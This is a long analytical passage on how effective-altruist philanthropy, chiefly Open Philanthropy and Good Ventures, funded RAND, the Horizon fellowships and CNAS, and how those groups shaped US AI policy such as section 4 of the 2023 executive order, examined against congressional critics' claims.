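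Matheny was already warning about AI and the design of advanced biological weapons when he testified to the Senate for RAND on 8 March 2023, the month before the first gift (Matheny, 2023), so his views did not come from the gifts. The money could pay for people and time, but nobody has shown that it paid for the work on the order. That work would certainly have fallen within the research fund's purpose of giving policymakers information on emerging technology. If the fund did pay for it, a private donor was paying for advice of a kind that RAND usually gives at the government's expense.

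### Alstott's six recommendations and section 4

On 19 September 2023 Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, alongside Gregory Allen of CSIS and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). Two of the three witnesses came from institutes that Open Philanthropy had funded. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott argued that the government needed to see every stage of an AI system, from the chips to the training run to the release, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it online. He proposed six measures, and Cruz later wrote that the order "captures all six".

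| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report large clusters; cloud companies were to report foreign customers who train large models | In part |
| Developers of the most powerful models follow security procedures against theft and leaks | Developers report what protection they have | In part |
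| Independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their safety tests | Barely |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | Nothing comparable | No |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and of the machines that make them check their customers | A screening framework covers customers, with force only for federally funded research | In part |
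| Sellers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers sequences; the order sets no length | In part |

The order's rules on computing clusters were considerably looser than Alstott's proposal. He suggested a threshold of about 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set it at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second within one data centre. Reaching that would have taken roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading chip of the time, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. He also wanted cloud companies to check anyone who ran a computation big enough to train a powerful AI, but the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules about foreign customers only.

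The closest match between Alstott's suggestions and the order is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Alstott suggested that security requirements could start at models trained with more than that, several times more than any existing system had used. The order used the same threshold for reporting instead. It required developers of models above the threshold to tell the government how they protected them, but a company with poor security could have complied by describing it truthfully.

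Alstott's third recommendation was the most ambitious, and of the subjects the order covered, this was where it fell furthest short of what he wanted. He compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. An independent reviewer would assess each stage, and an unsafe model would be held back until its developer had fixed it. Under section 4 of the order, a developer had to report how its model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm. No outside assessor took part, and officials gained no power to delay a release.

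Section 4 contains no safe harbour. Companies would want one mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and that protection generally requires an act of Congress.

Alstott wanted two separate requirements for synthetic genes, one to check the buyer and one to check the sequence. The order told the White House science office to write a framework containing both, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers who followed it. This requirement did not cover buyers without federal money. Alstott had said that screening could start, for example, with fragments of more than 50 base pairs. The April 2024 framework started at 200, with a plan to lower the threshold to 50 later.

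Cruz's claim therefore doesn't hold as stated. Section 4 addressed the subjects of five of the six recommendations but adopted none in full, and it omitted the sixth. The limits of presidential power probably explain much of the gap. Biden could demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, and attach conditions to federal grants, but he could not create a licensing system for AI by executive order.

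Even so, Alstott's testimony and the order overlap on five of six subjects and use the same threshold, which supports the reports that RAND's contribution was substantial. The overlap doesn't show who influenced whom. If RAND staff were already working with the White House in September, the testimony and the order could both have come from the same conversations. Two groups might also have chosen 10²⁶ separately, since it is a round number just above the computing power used to train the largest models of the day.

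The comparison does more to weaken Cruz's description of section 4 as a plan to control speech. Alstott's six recommendations deal with chips, model security, safety testing and pathogens, and none concerns what anyone may say or read. Section 4 came nearest to speech in its work on labelling AI-generated content, which has no counterpart in Alstott's list.

### What became of the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that the next administration might drop the reporting rules, or that the courts might reject this use of the Defense Production Act. An April 2024 RAND paper, which Cruz quoted with disapproval, also made the first point and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed his own AI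 order three days later.

The rules in section 4, which Open Philanthropy's money may have helped to shape, lasted less than fifteen months. RAND has since adapted to the new government. Its spokesperson told Fox News that much of its analysis now dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including AI evaluations, secure data centres and energy.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which gave instructions to the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, among others. Government testing of the most advanced models, carried out by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had also continued after Biden's order ended. Later in June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center would stop publishing its findings.

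### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

The 2023 order gave a large role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST was to write guidelines for testing AI, and a new AI Safety Institute within it would pay for some research by outside groups. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to ask NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, how the agency would choose those groups.

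Leaders of the House Science Committee wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism, according to Representative Foushee's office's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They wanted NIST to award money openly, hold recipients to the usual scientific standards, and brief the committee on its plans. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* covered the letter as a matter of research quality and did not mention RAND.

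DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) named RAND, though it acknowledged that the lawmakers had not. The lawmakers had linked to a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example of weak research. DailyAI speculated that RAND might be one of two groups that NIST had reportedly engaged, and that stricter regulation would follow if so. Politico's story about RAND and the executive order had come out within two days of the letter, which probably made people more likely to conflate the two.

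The criticism of the RAND report had some merit. The report had concluded that language models could assist in planning and carrying out a biological attack, and Alstott went further in his testimony, telling senators that existing models could already help with attacks that would cause pandemics. In January 2024, RAND published the full results of its experiment. Teams that planned an attack with the help of a language model did not produce measurably more workable plans than teams that had only the internet. The result applied to the models of 2023 and is weak evidence about later ones, but RAND had published a finding that weakened its own case for urgency, three months after the $10.5 million gift from a funder that took such risks very seriously.

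NIST does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, but it did answer written questions from the same committee after a hearing in May 2024. In two of these, the chairman, Frank Lucas, asked about the institute. NIST (2024) explained why the institute's vision document had taken so long and gave its 2025 budget request for the institute, $40.1 million, mainly to test advanced models before their release. It named no outside recipients in these replies.

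The same answers make the lawmakers' fear look somewhat premature. Congress had cut NIST's research account by $33 million for 2024, and the agency planned to take $12.3 million of that from grants and similar awards. It had already withdrawn the last year of funding from a forensic science centre it had supported for nine years. NIST was therefore unlikely to give large sums to AI safety groups, at RAND or anywhere else.

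### Cruz's letter to Matheny

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He asked for a detailed account of RAND's role in the order and the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it. He also asked who at RAND had been paid by another organisation, a question aimed at fellowships, and which federal grants and contracts RAND had received for work on misinformation or AI. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests, including one for a list of meetings. RAND had until 27 September to respond.

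One of his two reasons for suspicion was RAND's ties to AI companies that he thought would gain from the order. He pointed to Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and role at the Horizon fellowships, and to Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. He also cited $16 million from Open Philanthropy, which matches its two gifts in 2023, and called the funder "the charitable arm of these AI companies". That description is wrong. The money came mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, though Moskovitz still held his stake in Anthropic at the time.

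The trust seat is a better point. Anthropic published its description of the trust on 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified, so the head of RAND had a part in overseeing an AI company while his staff were advising on rules for such companies. But this does not show that the rules favoured Anthropic. The reporting duties applied to developers of models larger than any that existed, so they fell on a handful of rich companies, including Anthropic, and not on their smaller competitors. The order therefore burdened the companies that Cruz said it protected. He could reply that reporting might lead to licensing, which big companies can afford more easily than small ones, but that is an argument about later laws.

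Cruz's letter also accused RAND of taking part in censoring Americans online. Its evidence included two contracts from the Department of Homeland Security, in 2021 and 2022, for research on false and misleading information, and a RAND paper that suggested requirements for basic content moderation by AI companies. The government funded those contracts, and they have nothing to do with effective altruism. The letter combines complaints about two different funders, and evidence for one complaint does not support the other.

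RAND does not appear to have published a reply. Cruz was in the minority when he wrote and could do little to force one. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, but Trump revoked the order that same month, which removed much of the reason to find out who had written it.

### RAND's rules on conflicts and funding

In a footnote to both Matheny's and Alstott's testimony, RAND told Congress that it trains staff on conflicts of interest, screens projects for them and requires disclosure. It said it also publishes its findings openly, names the source of funding for published research, and has policies to protect its researchers' independence. In 2024 and 2025, reports from the Technology and Security Policy Center carried a note naming Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy among the centre's donors and stating that donors had no influence over the findings.

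Unlike senators listening to Alstott, readers of those reports could therefore see where the money came from. The footnote also says that testimony "is not a research publication". Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for emerging technology that April, but Alstott's written statement does not mention it. He said the opinions were his own and not those of RAND or its sponsors, but did not name the sponsors.

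Advice to the White House is even harder to trace. A researcher can send officials a draft provision without review or a funding note, and the draft may never become public. The tax limits on lobbying don't apply either, because they cover legislation and not executive orders. RAND's rule on naming funders covers its published research, but RAND influenced the 2023 order most directly through unpublished drafts and conversations.

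## The Horizon fellowships in Congress, agencies and think tanks

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, pays people with expertise in AI or biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks such as RAND. Fellows may therefore work as aides themselves, whereas think tank researchers write papers they hope aides will read or, as RAND's did, advise the White House from outside. Open Philanthropy paid for the first cohort, and critics say the programme puts people backed by a donor in the offices where AI policy is written. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that the host organisations direct the fellows' work.

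### How the fellowship works

Applications for the 2027 cohort were due by 30 August 2026. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants must know a technology well but need no policy experience. Past fellows include historians, lawyers, doctors and engineers.

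From January to March the new fellows train online and part-time so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and they finish with a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host. Horizon makes introductions and helps with applications and interviews, but each fellow decides which organisations to approach, and most receive several offers. Horizon starts paying a full-time salary when the placement begins, usually in the summer.

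| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Congress, agencies or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 and up | 12 months | Congress, agencies or think tanks |

Fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits. Some can renew for a second term, up to a total of two years. In 2023 most of them earned $105,000. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

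A newer programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, fits that principle less well. It sends experienced people to executive branch offices as fast as possible to work on AI security (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). It pays $170,000 to more than $200,000, and senior fellows start at $250,000. Horizon can argue that it needs people who could earn far more elsewhere, some of whom have already served in government. But few agencies could match $250,000 when the fellowship ends, so a senior fellow who wanted to stay would probably have to take a pay cut.

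Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, put the figure at 100% when Horizon had placed about 50 people. Since "policy" includes think tanks, neither figure measures how many fellows stay in government.

### Where the fellows go

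Open Philanthropy lists fifteen fellows in the first cohort, with ten placed at think tanks and other nonprofits, three at federal agencies and two in the Senate. By early 2026, Horizon had placed more than 80 people and was training another 35, its largest cohort so far, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) found nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If those fifteen were everyone Horizon had ever sent to Congress, they made up less than a fifth of its fellows at the time. No newer count by party appears to exist, and the 35 fellows of 2026 could have shifted the balance either way.

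The Republican majority among hosts counts against the idea that Horizon serves one party. It is weaker evidence that the programme has no agenda, because Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and anyone who wanted to influence legislation would have looked for work with the majority. Horizon has also built ties on the right through the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which have both hosted fellows. FAI runs its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Horizon and FAI ran a joint workshop in 2026, and past participants have gone on to both organisations' fellowships, according to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

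Congress has room for Horizon fellows. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced a bill to make AI companies report dangerous capabilities, was recruiting what looked like the first such aide. In most offices, AI is one of several subjects an aide covers, and technical knowledge comes mainly from committee staff.

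Horizon exists because of this shortage, but the shortage also weakens the assurance that hosts direct the fellows' work. A chief of staff can assign a fellow a memo on chip exports and reject its conclusion, but will struggle to notice what the memo left out if nobody else in the office understands chips.

### Donors and staff

Horizon began with $2,869,940 in seed money, usually reported in the press as $2.9 million, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2022 for what was then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In that first year, the money covered the cost of running the programme and grants to individual fellows and some of their host institutions. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit of his own yet, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project, though he says he ran it independently.

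Horizon later became a separate organisation and spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. In 2023 Good Ventures gave it $11,837,990 in general support, enough for more than four years at that rate. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, reports $30.1 million in grants from all donors between 2022 and 2024.

| Source | Amount, 2022–2024 | Share |
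|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% |
| Seven others | $0.9 million | 3% |

The second, third and fourth organizations in the table manage donor-advised funds. A donor recommends gifts from such an account, but only the charity that holds the account appears in the tax filing. More than half of the recorded money therefore came from people whose names aren't in the filings.

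Some of it may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had made "launch grants" to Horizon. For 2022, the year Horizon was founded, the filings show only $100,000 from an Open Philanthropy body and $6.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If the $6.5 million was a launch grant, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supplied about three-fifths of the total instead of two-fifths. Nobody has confirmed this, and other wealthy people in technology use the same foundation.

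Horizon's present donors are harder to establish. The compilation ends in 2024 and lists no payment from Good Ventures that year. Smaller donors in 2024 included the Packard Foundation, which gave $75,000, and the American arm of Giving What We Can, the EA pledge organisation, which gave $104,741. The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund had also given by 2023. Salaries and stipends alone for a cohort of 35 would cost roughly $5 million a year on the 2027 pay scale, so Horizon must have other large donors or considerable savings.

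After his doctorate in political science, Zwetsloot worked as a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, then joined the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped with hiring. He says he got the idea for Horizon there, because CSET kept meeting technical people it wanted but considered too risky to hire without policy experience. Horizon's senior director for programmes had also worked at CSET, and CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

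Horizon's policy is to refuse money from any donor who seems to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. This would exclude a donor who asked for a fellow to work on a particular bill, but it does little to exclude one who gives general support, without asking for anything, because they expect more AI expertise in government to lead to more attention to AI risk. Open Philanthropy filed its first grant to Horizon under "potential risks from advanced AI" and biosecurity, so it had policy concerns from the start.

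### Different rules for agencies and for Congress

Outsiders can pay people who work in government under two separate sets of rules. An agency can borrow a fellow under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law under which Ben Buchanan moved from Georgetown to the White House. The Act does not cover congressional offices, which take fellows under House or Senate ethics rules. The Washington Examiner incorrectly wrote that the Act lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress.

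Even in the agencies, the Act may not be the legal basis for every placement, because it requires 90 days' prior employment and Horizon starts paying fellows a salary only when their placement begins. Some agencies probably use a different hiring authority or borrow the fellow through another employer.

The House Ethics Committee lets a House office accept a fellow from a mid-career education programme while somebody else pays the salary. An organisation with no ties to a congressional office should run the programme. According to the committee's manual, the organisation should also be willing to state in writing that it sponsors the fellow, and members and their staff may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. The fundraising ban stops a member from using a friendly donor to expand the office's payroll.

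The rule that matters most for Horizon, as summarised by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), restricts fellows' work related to the interests of the organisation that sponsors them. POGO believes this effectively prevents companies and other groups from using fellowships as a back door for lobbying, if Congress follows the rule. It has asked Congress for further safeguards.

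What a fellow can work on depends largely on who counts as the sponsor. If it is Horizon, which says it has no policy positions, a fellow can work on almost anything, but if it is the donor behind Horizon, a fellow whose salary came from Good Ventures should arguably avoid AI legislation, which most hosts want help with. The sponsor was easier to identify for the two people who went to the Senate in 2022, because Open Philanthropy ran the programme under its own name. However, the House manual did not bind their offices, because the Senate has its own ethics committee and code.

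The broad reading would also cause problems for other programmes. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, and TechCongress places technologists there. A scientific society has an interest in research budgets, so a strict rule about indirect interests could bar its fellows from all science policy work. Horizon differs mainly in how much of its money came from one donor and in how specific that donor's concerns about AI are.

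Horizon also helps fund these alternatives. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of Horizon's donors may therefore be supporting fellows who do not appear on Horizon's list.

### Politico's investigation and Cruz's letters

Politico brought the programme to wide attention on 13 October 2023 with its investigation *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them in key congressional offices. Fortune's newsletter repeated the findings four days later. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the influence as covert and the funder as tied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

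Open Philanthropy's page about the grant names every fellow and host in the first cohort, so "covert" is too strong a word for that cohort. But a lobbyist or constituent who met one of those fellows in a Senate office would have had no particular reason to check a foundation's website. The charge of secrecy is fairer if it means that people dealing with the fellows often didn't know who paid them.

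Some AI researchers complained instead that Open Philanthropy's network focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms. Zwetsloot answered that Horizon was "very careful not to take policy positions" and that fellows and hosts set their own agendas. He gave examples of work outside catastrophic AI risk: one fellow had helped run the health department's free Covid test and mask programme, and others had studied the state of biotechnology in Russia or how to audit AI tools for fairness.

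On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation (NSF) about AI staffing. President Biden's executive order on AI had required more than 100 actions, and the White House said that agencies had met their deadlines while hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*.

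In his letter to the NSF, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked for the name, office and duties of everyone working there under the personnel act or a similar programme, with copies of their agreements. He also asked how many existing employees had taken on AI work. Giving the work to existing staff is perhaps the likeliest solution to the puzzle, as agencies often meet deadlines this way.

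Cruz's letter cited Politico for the claim that fellows might be serving their organisations' funders, and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Of those three, only Commerce received a letter. Cruz also named two officials who had worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their careers raise a fair question about people who move from AI companies into government, but neither example shows a nonprofit paying an official's salary.

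His claim about the lack of records was better supported. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found in 2022 that OPM did not know how often agencies used the Act. The NSF alone had requested funds for 1,630 such positions, and its budget request did not name the institutions that would send the people.

The letters made the charge better known but added no evidence for it. The agencies had until 15 July to answer, and neither they nor Cruz appears to have published any replies. Axios had suggested that the letters could lead to a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate, but there is no public sign that one followed after Cruz became committee chairman in January 2025.

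### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

The Washington Examiner's November 2025 report connects individual fellows to limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Horizon's profile of one fellow, who worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, lists work "supporting export controls". Another fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers such controls, and studied how they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

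These profiles are a little awkward for Horizon. An organisation can describe its fellows' work without taking positions, but a profile that presents support for export controls as an accomplishment will look like approval to many readers.

The report's main example is the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy the most advanced chips before foreign ones. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office. While the fellow was there, the office also wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office didn't respond.

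Tim Stretton of POGO sees a conflict of interest in such arrangements. He told reporters that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws for their field. Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that each host organisation has full control over what its fellow works on. It says it doesn't screen candidates for their opinions. An unnamed person close to Horizon said some fellows doubted the case for export controls. The Examiner noted that several fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI or against heavy regulation.

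Stretton's wording goes further than the evidence. Horizon is a nonprofit, its largest known donor made his fortune at Facebook, and Moskovitz and Tuna had given away their shares in Anthropic by the time Banks introduced the bill. A more careful charge would be that a donor with strong views on AI helped pay for people who advise Congress on AI. Horizon's reply doesn't rebut that charge, because Banks can direct a fellow's work and still depend on the fellow's judgement about which chips matter.

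### What would show that a fellow changed a bill

So far, the evidence on the GAIN AI Act shows only that a fellow worked in the office that produced the bill. To establish the fellow's influence, an investigator would first need to know whether the fellow worked on the bill and, if so, from what date. Successive drafts and the accompanying memos and emails could then show which provisions the fellow proposed and which Banks or his other staff had already requested.

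Even if a fellow wrote the entire bill, they might not have changed anything important. Aides ordinarily draft what their senator wants, and Banks was a well-known critic of China before he entered the Senate. An investigator would have to find where the text departed from what the office had planned, then check whether the change brought it closer to what Horizon's donors wanted. The most damaging evidence would be a message about the bill from a donor or from Horizon, but nobody has produced one.

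Such records are difficult to get because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. The Examiner used the act to learn how the government had paid for Buchanan, but could not have used it to demand Banks's drafts. Former colleagues could talk, or the office could release the papers itself.

Since most fellows get several offers, some offices must want a fellow and fail to get one. A researcher could check whether offices that got a fellow went on to introduce different AI bills from similar offices that were turned down. This would account for the fact that members who ask for AI experts already care about AI. But with only about fifteen congressional placements by late 2025, the result would depend heavily on one or two active senators.

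### The career advice of 80,000 Hours

Many of the people Horizon helps into Washington were influenced before they applied by 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers. Its guide *The US AI policy landscape* describes where in government readers could do most to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The guide is open about this purpose, and suggests starting with the issues that seem most important and working backwards to the policies and institutions that could address them. For someone worried about an AI takeover, for instance, it suggests work on mandatory safety evaluations or research funding.

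In the White House, the guide singles out five offices, including the National Security Council and the budget office. In Congress, it advises that the Senate usually matters more than the House, committees more than members' personal offices, and the majority more than the minority. It recommends fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress to people who want to get close to policymaking quickly. It also names think tanks and advocacy groups it considers promising, and offers individual advice and a job board.

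Other parts of the guide fit less well with the image of an organised infiltration. It tells beginners not to insist on AI jobs, since answering phones in a congressional office may teach them more. It also warns that White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever their own views. Yet it also describes the route to influence that worries critics, in which new administrations recruit from think tanks and the people they hire bring their former employers' ideas and priorities with them.

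80,000 Hours sends readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website that Horizon runs, for practical advice. The effective altruism movement's site also advertised the fellowship in a listing called *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, under the heading "Global catastrophic risks". Many of the people who see these notices already worry about AI catastrophe, though Horizon may well ignore candidates' opinions when it chooses among them.

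It is unclear how far this affects the cohorts, because nobody seems to have published how many fellows came through EA channels. Horizon recruits well beyond those channels. Harvard's careers service advertised the workshop with FAI. Binghamton, a public university in New York State, sent its students the call for 2027 and described the fellowship as a way to start a career in the federal government, without mentioning catastrophe or effective altruism.

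## CNAS, the Wilson Center and other established institutes

Most of the well-known Washington institutes predate effective altruists' interest in AI policy and have many donors besides effective altruists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is the most useful one to study because it publishes a list of its donors, has received money from Open Philanthropy for AI work since 2017, and has a chief executive who helps choose Anthropic's board.

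### CNAS and its AI grants

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who both went on to senior posts in the Obama administration, founded CNAS in 2007 to work on defence and foreign policy. Open Philanthropy began funding work there in August 2017 with a grant that allowed Richard Danzig to write *Technology Roulette*. Open Philanthropy repeated the paper's argument in its case for founding CSET, and later renewed and enlarged the grant so that Danzig could present the argument to American officials and to security leaders abroad.

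The next grants were small. One paid CNAS $24,350 to explore possible projects on AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy. Another supported projects on AI and security by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and the institute's best-known writer on military AI. A third funded a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*. The group was to look for confidence-building measures for military uses of AI, meaning steps that make states less likely to blunder into a conflict.

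The scale of Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) changed in July 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* first listed that month's grant at $4,816,710. The funder raised the amount in April 2024, and Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* gives the higher figure. Good Ventures also records a successor grant that is over 60% larger.

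| Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Planning of AI governance projects | $24,350 | Not given |
| Working group on military AI | $101,187 | 18 months |
| Projects by Paul Scharre | $116,744 | Not given |
| AI policy and governance (July 2022) | $5,149,398 | Three years |
| AI policy and governance (successor grant) | $8,324,325 | Three years |
| **Total, without Danzig's grants** | **$13,716,004** | |

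The two large grants have almost no publicly recorded conditions. Each is for "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance", and CNAS can choose the questions, authors and conclusions. This is less restrictive than funding for a particular report, but more restrictive than the general support that CSET received, because CNAS can't spend the money on its work about Ukraine or the defence budget.

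Some of the work that followed these grants would probably have happened without them. Scharre was already writing at CNAS in 2016 about the danger of accidents with autonomous weapons, before the earliest of the grants, so they don't explain his concern about AI going wrong. Other foundations also pay for closely related work. In June 2024 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, renewed its support for a CNAS project on competition with China in AI and quantum technology. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security*, the project continues unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts about military AI, and one of its tasks is to write a shared glossary. Open Philanthropy's working group had a very similar purpose.

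The grants seem to have increased how much CNAS could do. The first three in the table would have paid for perhaps one or two researchers for a year. The 2022 grant was about twenty times as large as those three together, enough to fund a standing team.

### How much of CNAS's income this is

CNAS reports gifts in bands, not exact amounts, so Coefficient Giving's share of its funding has to be estimated. In the year to September 2025, CNAS listed Coefficient Giving in the top band, $500,000 and above, with Amazon, Northrop Grumman and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

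If CNAS received the two large grants in equal yearly parts, the first was worth about $1.7 million a year and the second about $2.8 million. If every other donor gave the minimum for its band, the others supplied about $8.1 million in total, and Coefficient's share was at most a quarter. If donors below the top band gave the maximum and the other three in the top band gave $500,000 each, the share could be as low as 9%, or lower still if Amazon or the Pentagon gave several million. A fair guess is between a tenth and a quarter, which puts CNAS between RAND, where Good Ventures supplied 3% to 7% of revenue, and CSET, where Open Philanthropy supplied most of it.

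The other donors have strong interests of their own. The table gives a selection.

| Type of donor | $250,000 or more | $100,000–$249,999 | $50,000–$99,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-linked funders | Coefficient Giving | Founders Pledge | |
| US government | Pentagon AI office; Defense Threat Reduction Agency | DARPA; European Command | |
| Other governments | Japan | Taiwan's representative office | Germany |
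| Defence contractors | Northrop Grumman | Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, RTX | BAE Systems, Boeing |
| Technology companies | Amazon | Google, Meta, Intel, Qualcomm | Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| Foundations | Carnegie Corporation; Smith Richardson | Hewlett; Open Society | Rockefeller Brothers Fund |

These donors have conflicting interests. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, another donor, want to sell more chips abroad, while many effective altruists want tighter limits on sales to China. Whatever CNAS publishes on chip exports will displease one of its donors, but CNAS as a whole can afford to lose any one of them, which is the best argument for having many.

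It works less well for the AI programme. If Coefficient withdrew, CNAS would survive and might well keep writing about military AI and competition with China, which also interest the Pentagon and the Carnegie Corporation. Work on the dangers of the most advanced models would be the hardest to continue. Founders Pledge, the second EA-linked funder on the list, is much smaller. Its *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a grant of $156,770 to improve how the US government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI.

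CNAS also lists a contribution of between $250,000 and $499,999 from a company called DALHAP Investments "via The RAND Corporation". This entry is harder to classify. CNAS names both the source and the route, which is more than many institutes would do, but readers who don't know DALHAP learn little from its name.

### CNAS's rules on donors and authors

CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its publications and events and takes no institutional positions, so each paper gives only its authors' views. It also says it doesn't lobby or represent anyone's interests. It limits foreign-funded work to research and academic activity, and it promises to name all its donors on its website every year.

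CNAS's donor disclosure is fairly good, with two gaps. The top band has no upper limit, so a gift of $500,000 looks the same as one of $3 million. The list also doesn't show which programme each donor funds. Good Ventures' records fill both gaps for Coefficient, but Amazon and Northrop Grumman publish nothing comparable about their gifts to CNAS.

The larger omission in CNAS's published statement is a rule about posts that the institute's leaders hold elsewhere. The statement covers only money that comes to the institute. Anthropic is not among the donors listed for the year to September 2025, and the list does not disclose that CNAS's chief executive had a formal role at Anthropic, one of the companies CNAS researchers write about.

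### How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But the form only permits directors to consider the public, and they have little reason to do so when it costs money if shareholders alone can elect and remove them.

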